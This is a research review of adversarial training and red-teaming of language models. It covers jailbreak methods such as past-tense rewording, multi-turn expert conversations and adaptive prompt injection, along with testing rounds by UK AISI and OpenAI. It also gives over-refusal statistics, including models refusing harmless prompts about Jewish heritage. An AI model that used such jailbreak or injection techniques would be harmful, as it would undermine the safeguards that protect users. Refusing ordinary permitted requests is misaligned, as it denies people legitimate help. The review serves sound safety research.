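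Damage may also be concentrated on harmless inputs that resemble the attacks, so developers need to test these inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running computer program. A model that has learned to refuse anything about killing will refuse this question, and a test of ordinary questions might not include anything like it.

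*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that testing a defense only on ordinary tasks can miss an increase in refusals of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Two of the language-model defenses it compares led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks on average. On XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, the undefended model refused about 12%. One of the two defenses raised that rate by 8 percentage points and the other by 16. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines harmless prompts that models began to refuse after a safety intervention. These prompts lay closer to a classifier's boundary between harmful and harmless than the prompts the models still answered.

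| Result | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The old model also fails on the new failures | The retraining exposed them | Keep collecting attacks |
| The new model fails on old successes, about as often as a control retrained on ordinary data | Any retraining would do this | Don't blame the adversarial data |
| The new model fails on old successes, more often than the control | The adversarial data induced the failures | Change the data or its share of the mixture |
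| The new model blocks the attacks but also harmless inputs like them | It learned a surface feature of the attacks | Add harmless counterparts |

### What a small dose of challenge data reveals

A related test is meant to find out why a model fails on a set of difficult examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models trained on an ordinary dataset, trained them further on at most 1,000 examples from a "challenge" set, and tested them on new examples from both sources. Software generated these challenge sets by altering existing examples or adding distracting sentences, so they weren't written by people trying to fool a model.

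Before the extra training, each model did worse on the challenge test than on the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen to this gap.

| Outcome | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the ordinary score holds up | The original training data lacked such examples | Negation: 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap |
| Neither score changes much | The model itself has a weakness | Length mismatch: a gap of about 2.5% remained |
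| The ordinary score falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Distracting sentences: 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap, but the ordinary score fell by 7% |

The first two examples come from language inference and use ESIM, a neural network older than BERT. For the negation test, software added "and false is not true" to the end of each statement. This doesn't change the right answer, but the models had learned to treat words like "not" as a sign of contradiction. Training on 100 of these examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the original training data, mostly fixed the problem, so the model evidently could handle such statements once it had seen a few.

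For the length test, software lengthened the passages by adding "and true is true" five times. Extra training didn't help with these passages or with misspelled words. A version of ESIM that also processed individual letters did no better on the misspellings. Liu and colleagues call this a fundamental weakness of the model, but 1,000 training examples may have been too few.

The third example is a version of SQuAD in which every passage ends with a misleading sentence. The question-answering model BiDAF probably improved by learning to ignore the last sentence. That works on the altered passages but makes the model miss any answer in the last sentence of an ordinary passage.

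Numerical reasoning also fell into the third group. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, which is surprisingly few for learning arithmetic, and its ordinary accuracy dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three rules would label 82% of the test correctly without any arithmetic:

- If neither text contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the statement contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
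- If only the passage does, answer "entailment".

This casts doubt on an encouraging result from *Adversarial NLI*. After training that included the adversarial data, and then tuning on examples of this same numerical test, RoBERTa scored 80.6% on it. The three rules score slightly higher, so RoBERTa may have become better at picking up the rules instead of at reasoning about numbers.

The third outcome can also make two datasets seem to conflict more than they do. The extra training used only challenge examples, with no ordinary ones to preserve what the model already knew. Liu and colleagues also reported the training settings that gave the best challenge score, which may not have been the best for ordinary accuracy. But *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same pattern in a newer model, RoBERTa, on questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved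 accuracy on altered tests and lowered it on the original ones.

### How far a repair spreads in language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests using examples, which can't cover every possible wording. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that many models refused a harmful request but answered when it was phrased as a question about the past. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% with direct requests to 88% with 20 past-tense attempts per request.

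The researchers then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations so the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything, and tested it on 50 other harmful requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the added training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
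|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

All the retrained versions used the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,000 in the 2% version to about 900 in the 30% version. The extra refusals are clearly induced failures, since the original model answered 97 of the 100 harmless requests and the 30% version answered only 39. The mixture matters because the 5% version already blocked every attack, and higher shares of refusals increased over-refusal without improving protection.

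The repair could have made the model refuse more harmless requests than the test found. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the test didn't measure whether the repaired model would still answer an ordinary question about history. It is also unclear from the results whether the repair helped against other kinds of rewording. In the *TRIDENT* experiment, which used a different model, past-tense training gave some protection against one other type of disguise and none against another.

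*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) got much broader protection from far fewer original attacks. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy, in the same style but with different harmful requests, and then used these to retrain a separate classifier that screens each message before it reaches the chatbot.

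This cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It also cut the success rate of modified versions that the classifier had not seen, such as those using a different code to hide words, by 93.6%. Without the imitations, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations.

Peng and colleagues also tried filters that search for fixed patterns of text. These worked well on the original strategies, but their protection weakened much more than the classifier's when the attacks changed. The filters depended on particular wording, whereas the classifier had apparently learned something more general about each strategy.

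But to test whether a repair generalized, *Rapid Response* used only variants of attack strategies in the training data. The researchers chose these variants in advance instead of letting someone search for weaknesses in the repaired classifier. They also measured false alarms on real ChatGPT queries that had already been filtered to remove inappropriate content. Refusals rose only slightly, but few of those queries would have resembled an attack.

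Later studies have looked at attacks from other families, with mixed results. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defense on different selections of examples from five attack methods. Some selections protected well against unfamiliar attacks and others less well, so the choice of examples mattered as well as their number.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for a defense that adjusts selected parts of a language model. The defense rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on three kinds of harmful prompt. It rejected 96.4% when trained only on undisguised harmful requests, even though it had seen no attack techniques. It rejected 98.3% when trained only on human-written attack templates and 97.2% when trained only on one kind of machine-made attack. All four versions refused between 10% and 11.5% of the prompts in the over-refusal test.

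One possible explanation is that the model could already recognize disguised harmful requests and only needed a stronger tendency to refuse them. If so, a repair could work well beyond its training examples. However, an average can hide a weak spot, and the figures don't measure how well the defense would hold up against people trying to break it.

### Training against one attack and testing with another

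The clearest evidence of how protection spreads comes from models that score texts. In a search engine, a retriever finds relevant passages and a reranker puts the best ones first. A third type, the reward model, rates a chatbot's possible replies during training. An attack succeeds when it makes the model give a text the wrong score, such as one that puts an irrelevant passage at the top of the results.

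In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained all three types of model against one kind of attack at a time, then tested each model against the other kinds. Software generated all the attacks. Some made simple edits to letters and words, some swapped words, and some inserted an unrelated sentence or a copy of the search query. For "guided" swaps, the software used the model's internal calculations to choose the words. For "natural" swaps, another language model suggested words that fit the context.

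The table gives the correlation between training strength and the model's robustness to each attack. A value near 1 means robustness rose steadily with stronger training, a value near 0 means there was no consistent effect, and a negative value means robustness tended to fall. Tamber and colleagues report the insertion rows with the opposite sign. "Shifted inputs" refers to training with small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model.

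| Model and test attack | Trained on simple edits | Trained on guided swaps | Trained on shifted inputs | Trained on insertions | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever: simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever: guided swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: natural swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
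| Retriever: inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reranker: simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker: guided swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker: natural swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker: inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker: inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model: simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
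| Reward model: guided swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reward model: natural swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model: inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on edits or swaps, which alter words in similar ways, helped against other edits and swaps but often did little against insertions, which add new material. Training on insertions did little against edits and swaps in the two search models, but it did help in the reward model.

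The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size. For the retriever, training on guided swaps has a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to guided swaps. But at medium strength, these attacks still succeeded every time, needing an average of 18 edits instead of 16. The reranker trained on insertions improved far more. The success rate of inserted sentences fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, but that of simple edits rose from 94.2% to 96.2%.

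That small rise is weak evidence of an induced failure. Tamber and colleagues tested only whether improvements were statistically significant, so some of the negative values in the table could be due to chance. The untrained models were already very easy to fool with edits and swaps, so most of the remaining failures were old ones.

Combining four kinds of training, all except paraphrases, usually gave the best overall protection. For the reranker, it reduced the success rate of inserted sentences to 0.3%, but that of simple edits only to 80.8%. The reranker's average score for ordinary search quality rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4.

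### Nine rounds of repair in the game of Go

Board games allow a cleaner test of repeated repair, because the rules decide who wins and software can train a new opponent after every round. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. The opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the opponent captures it.

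In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested two ways of repairing this weakness by retraining. KataGo's developer had already added positions from known attacks to the program's training data, so the researchers trained new opponents against the updated versions. They also retrained KataGo themselves over nine rounds. In each round, they trained it to beat the latest opponent, then trained the opponent to beat the repaired KataGo.

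KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, so the table includes this number.

| Version of KataGo | Opponent | Positions examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any repair | Original attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, after a year of repairs | New attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after training on that attacker's positions | Same attacker | 4,096 | 3% |
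| May 2024 | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
| After the nine-round experiment | Attacker from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% |
| After the nine-round experiment | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After the nine-round experiment | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against and kept beating those from earlier rounds. A test using only those attackers would have made the repairs look almost complete. But newly trained attackers again won most of their games with variations on the same trick, changing the size and position of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Human players would find all these variations about equally easy to stop.

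This result is less encouraging than the one in *Rapid Response*, although both concern variations within one family of attacks, possibly because Peng and colleagues fixed their variations in advance. The Go attackers could practice against the repaired program until they found a variation that worked, as human attackers can with a chatbot.

The repairs helped somewhat. Two attackers trained separately from the nine rounds won most games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it examined 4,096. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536. Training that attacker took about a quarter as much computing power as training KataGo.

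Tseng and colleagues also ran the new attackers against old versions of KataGo and found that most of the weaknesses were old. The attacker from the ninth round beat every earlier version from the experiment, so repeated repair had exposed more of an existing weakness.

A repair can seem to create a weakness that older models already had. One attack avoided rings and instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version but did worse against older ones. KataGo's developer found that older versions also misjudged the positions this attack produced, so the attacker had probably just learned to steer one particular version into them. The same could happen with a chatbot if a long conversation causes only the new model to fail, so running the whole attack on the old model might miss a weakness that both models share.

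The repaired version lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both programs examined 4,096 positions per move. It had become weaker at ordinary Go, though harder to beat with known tricks. The attack data may not be the only cause, because the researchers also simplified KataGo's usual training by using a single set of rules and switching off several features. They did not train a control version with the same simplifications but no attacks.

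Nobody wrote this training data by hand, and a Go position is very different from a sentence, but the experiment shows that nine rounds of successful repairs can leave a family of failures largely intact, even in a program with superhuman skill. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might work, because KataGo could learn to resist any fixed attack with little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as the repairs did.

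### Over-refusal in recent models

Over-refusal is the most widely measured side effect of safety training in chatbots. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to words and phrases in the harmful training examples that models learn to associate with refusal. Over-refusal remained strong when general harmless instructions were added to the training data, but harmless examples containing those words and phrases reduced it much more, even in smaller numbers. This fits the hate speech results of Vidgen and colleagues, whose classifier raised fewer false alarms once its training data included harmless counterparts.

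Over-refusal varies widely between models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. The table shows results for five of them on the OR-Bench prompts. Another language model judged the replies.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that drew an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
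| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe, and Qwen's results suggest that a model can do well on both measures. But these models differ in their training data, methods and developers, so the comparison can't show how retraining would change any one model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment is better evidence of that because they compared versions of the same model.

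Some of the refusals resemble an old fault in hate speech classifiers, which flagged neutral sentences that mentioned a person's identity. When a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B refused to reply on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. The later Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people.

The strongest commercial models now answer nearly all of the older test prompts. In August 2026, Jordan, in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from over-refusal tests, and found that the older tests left little room for further improvement. Developers may have solved much of the problem of over-refusal, or they may have trained their models on these well-known prompts or similar ones.

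Models still have trouble with specialized requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models screened biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the harmless ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either.

The difficulty of the material seems to matter, not just its topic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a set of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one standard exam but 26% from a harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while blocking attacks equally well. This over-refusal may therefore shrink as classifiers become more capable, even if developers keep training them on similar attacks.

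The form of a prompt can also trigger a refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of harmless requests written in the style of attacks, with role-play or hypothetical scenarios. People who use a chatbot to write fiction or practice difficult conversations might often run into such refusals.

Testing a repaired model only on harmless prompts can miss new failures to refuse harmful ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to give psychologically informed refusals. The model then complied with almost none of the harmful requests in one safety test, and its over-refusal stayed between 3.6% and 9.2%. But XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts worded like its harmless ones. The original model refused 59% of these and the retrained model only 17%, so at least 84 prompts that the original had refused were no longer refused. The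 paper suggests that the retrained model treated them as outside the kind of request it had learned to refuse.

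## Large language models under continued human attack

Most attackers in the experiments so far were crowdworkers or contractors with one narrow task, such as getting a description of an injury past a filter. People who attack a deployed chatbot may be specialists. They can spend days on it, share what works and try to get any of thousands of harmful answers. Their results show how well current models resist skilled, motivated attackers.

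These results show much less about causes. Companies keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders rarely know whether a new model was trained on the attacks that broke the old one. Developers often change the model's size and the filters around it at the same time, while the attackers gain experience. Companies also usually don't let outsiders attack a control model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

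Most of the evidence is about jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many such requests. The rest of the evidence is about prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

### Expert conversations in 2024

In 2024, researchers mostly tested defenses with software that sent the model a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead asked experienced human testers to attack four defenses through multi-turn conversations. Each defense protected the same small model, Llama 3 8B, and the testers tried to get it to answer 240 harmful requests.

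A tester had up to 30 minutes per request. Another tester could start from scratch if the first attempt worked only partly or a reviewer rejected it. A human reviewer and then a language model had to agree that the reply was harmful. The table's software column counts a request as broken if any of six automated attacks succeeded.

| Defense | Requests broken by software | Requests broken by people | Average minutes per successful attempt | Estimated minutes per success, counting failures |
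|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 | 42 |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 | 27 |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 | 17 |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' figure) | 70.4% | 16.5 | 29 |

According to the paper's summary, people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. That is true of CYGNET, and of LAT if each automated attack is counted separately. But people succeeded against RR on only about half of the requests, and automated attacks had already beaten DERTA on most of them.

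Li and colleagues found no consistent link between the attack success rate against a defense and the average time per successful attack. But their averages leave out the time testers spent on failed attacks. The last column includes that time by assuming that each failure took one tester the full 30 minutes. By that rough estimate, RR was the hardest to break, which is consistent with its lower attack success rate.

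None of the four defenses is known to have been trained on human conversations like these. LAT was trained against artificial changes to the numbers inside the model, and RR was trained on software-generated adversarial examples. DERTA was trained to refuse partway through a harmful reply, and CYGNET is a closed commercial product. Li and colleagues excluded defenses trained against one particular attack. The study shows that other kinds of training gave poor protection against human experts, but doesn't test training on human attacks.

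The conversations were also a new kind of input for these defenses. About 92% of the successful ones took more than one message, whereas the software could send only one. Attackers had also done much better against the offensive-language classifiers once they could work within a conversation. Nobody in the 2024 study attacked an undefended Llama, so the results don't show how much harder the defenses made the testers' job. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, which developers can use for training.

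### Software that adapts to each defense

A year later, a larger study found that defenses could fail just as badly against software that adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with programs that revise their attacks based on the defended model's responses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automatic scoring can mistake a meaningless reply for a harmful one.

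At least six of the 12 defenses depended on training with attacks. Three retrained the language model itself, and the other three were separate filters trained to recognize known attacks. The figures for the filters come from tests in which they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | What the developers trained | Success of adaptive software |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers (tested by Li and colleagues as RR) | The language model | 100% |
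| StruQ | The language model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | The language model | 96% |
| PromptGuard | A filter | 94% |
| Protect AI Detector | A filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | A filter | 71% |

Software generated the adversarial examples for the three language models. People may have written some of the known attacks in the filters' training data, but the study doesn't separate these from the rest.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of the test tasks, compared with 74% without any defense. Some of PIGuard's resistance therefore probably came from blocking harmless material, a side effect that also appeared in the over-refusal tests.

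MetaSecAlign is an adversarially retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows what the retraining changed. The success rate of a stored attack fell from 35% to 5%. The adaptive software's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%, but the median number of queries it needed for its first success rose from 14 to 37. Redwood's retraining had likewise slowed its contractors without stopping them.

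MetaSecAlign had been trained on simple injections without tools, so the drop to 5% shows that some of the protection carried over to agents. The retrained model also completed 73% of the test tasks, up from 57%, so retraining evidently changed more than its resistance to attack. Nasr and colleagues had no comparison version of Llama retrained without the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. They point to image classifiers, where adversarial training has worked only when software generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

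Some defenses avoid the problem by restricting what the agent can do, for example by making it settle on a plan before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues left these defenses out because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of their scenarios. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful.

### A prize competition with more than 500 people

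The same study included a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to inject instructions into AI agents across 40 challenges with different tasks, models and defenses. They could watch what the agent did but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every challenge.

People and the adaptive software both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each, while the software succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries. The human result counts a success by anyone in a crowd that often numbered in the hundreds, whereas the software had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the software.

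The human attackers' collective success shows that every combination still had weaknesses, but not that a typical attacker would find them. The collective result may matter more to a defender than how a typical attacker would do, because one successful attacker can tell the others.

In the competition, people also attacked models protected by two of the trained filters, PromptGuard and the Protect AI Detector. For each filter, they attacked six models on the same task with and without it. The success rate was higher with the filter in nine of the 12 comparisons, lower in one and unchanged in two. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it.

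The prizes rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already won kept submitting shorter versions. Contestants could also apply what they had learned in one challenge to the next. For these reasons, the figures don't show that the filters helped the attackers, but they also give no sign that training the filters on known attacks made human success rarer. A better test would randomly assign people to the filtered or unfiltered model and measure how long each person took to succeed for the first time.

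### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with AI companies to attack their safeguards, has made the most direct measurements of the effort experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

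That is only one search on each model, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two models were equally hard to break and the expert was equally likely to succeed at any moment, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that UK AISI did not choose the pair for its contrast, which it may have done to illustrate the trend.

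The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the earlier model, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes excludes the work of discovering it. On the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack. The rise from minutes to hours therefore reflects both the fixing of known weaknesses and any increase in the difficulty of finding new ones.

UK AISI credits the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. The figures can't show how much each contributed. Even if companies trained their models on every attack testers reported, most of the improvement could have come from monitoring.

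Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, describes a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Model size can't explain the difference, which the speaker attributes to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests.

That thirtyfold difference is good evidence that deliberate work on safeguards can make a model harder to attack. It is equally good evidence that the improvement was local, since little of the protection spread to other harmful requests. Some of this narrowness may be intentional. A filter that looks only for dangerous biology won't block harmful requests on other topics, and UK AISI notes that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend without refusing legitimate requests.

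General ability doesn't seem to make models robust. UK AISI compared different models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition on AI agents succeeded against them. The science scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), which makes it less likely that safeguards improved just because models got smarter. However, the comparison uses stored attacks, which may be biased against the models they first beat.

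UK AISI saw much less progress with models that anyone can download. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters. The developer can't patch copies that people already have, so continued repair protects only the models that a company runs on its own computers.

### Repeated rounds against OpenAI's models

In 2026, OpenAI and UK AISI ran something close to a series of adversarial rounds. The testers reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed its system in response, and the testers attacked again. The results are public for two successive models, although both sets of tests concerned cybersecurity.

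The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the next model in July, describes several more rounds of testing. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before the launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

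Testers broke one model in six hours and the next "within hours", but the repairs may have achieved more than these times suggest, especially if the testers' access or skill grew between the two models. The testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't. They could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations and the filters' verdicts as they worked. They may also have improved with practice.

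Four private organizations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, using both human and automated methods. Many of their testers had tested earlier OpenAI models and built up their techniques over time. OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before it launched the model. It describes these fixes as changes to its policies and the safeguards around the model, so they aren't clear examples of retraining on human-written attacks.

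OpenAI gives a before-and-after figure only for an automated attack. It ran software that searched for universal jailbreaks for the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The best jailbreak initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards. After further repairs, the model completed none under the same attack, which confirms only that OpenAI fixed one known attack.

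### New training for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put more emphasis on training the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model.

A comparison like this can make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of stored tests, partly on cybersecurity, whose prompts came from software instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this is why the earlier models do badly. The test sets of *Adversarial NLI* had the same problem.

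OpenAI tried to check whether Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Half of the stored prompts came from an attacking program that hadn't supplied any training data. In another test, different programs talked with Astra and adapted their approach to its answers. OpenAI based these programs on its internal testing exercises and kept them out of training. It says they were quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra did better against them than earlier models did.

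This is the best evidence in OpenAI's documents that robustness training protects against unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI designed both sets of attackers, so they may share weaknesses that an outsider wouldn't have. The attackers were also software, and the competition run by Nasr and colleagues showed that people can succeed at attacks when software fails.

Astra also resisted prompt injections better. On average, it withstood 99.79% of injection attempts, up from 96.23%, so successful attacks fell from about 38 per 1,000 to about 2. At that rate, an attacker who can try thousands of times still has a good chance of success. The tests also resemble the training, because OpenAI measured the result with tests from GPT-Red, the automated attacker it had trained Astra against.

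OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra, which it describes as a way to make sure that they stay fixed. Kiela and colleagues had recommended this kind of check for data collected in rounds. It should reveal whether new training has undone old repairs, but passing it is no evidence that the model resists new jailbreaks.

### What rising effort and continued success imply

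Several results besides the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours support the case for real robustness. One model was about 30 times harder to break on the topic its developers had protected most, a difference that its size and general ability can't explain. Breaking MetaSecAlign took more than twice as many queries as breaking the model it came from, and Astra improved against attackers not used in its training. The testers who kept breaking GPT-5.6 had access and practice that few criminals could match.

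Hours of searching are also riskier for a real attacker than for an invited tester, because OpenAI may review, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly set off its monitors. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak. If most people who want to misuse a model give up or lose their accounts before they find a jailbreak, a safeguard can prevent a lot of harm even though experts can still break it.

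However, if the coverage argument is right, failures should eventually become scarce. The people looking hardest for them are still finding them. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and repairing the ones it reported for GPT-5.6 didn't stop it from finding more in the next round. By the end of the prize competition, attackers had broken every combination. If repairs were close to covering the ways of attacking these models, at least some of these efforts should have failed.

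The time it takes to break a model also gives little protection if later attackers can reuse the first one's work. The expert who broke the earlier model in 10 minutes was using someone else's discovery. Better software can reduce the time too, as Redwood's tools did for its contractors. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique might replace a day of an expert's work with mostly computing time.

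A model can become much harder to break and still have plenty of weaknesses, so the figures for effort and success are consistent. The evidence of rising effort is convincing mainly for biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their defenses. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's published times don't clearly rise between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but the testers had unusual access, so their times are a poor guide to what outsiders would need.

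OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but can also hinder harmless users. Some of the extra effort needed to attack the model may therefore come from a stricter threshold for blocking activity. By contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra both handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones, which a stricter threshold alone wouldn't achieve.

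Resistance to attack does not necessarily make ordinary conversations safer. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write the last reply again. From this simulation, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of forbidden content on average. Sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The simulation measures what the model writes before any outside filter can block it, so it doesn't test those filters, the part of the system that OpenAI had strengthened most.

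Developers could measure how much training on human-written attacks contributes. Each time testers report a batch of jailbreaks, a company could randomly select half of the attack types and train one copy of the model on those jailbreaks. It would train a second copy on the same amount of ordinary data and give both copies identical filters. Testing both on the remaining jailbreaks would show whether the training also protects against other kinds of attack. New testers who didn't know which copy they were attacking could then record how long each took to break.
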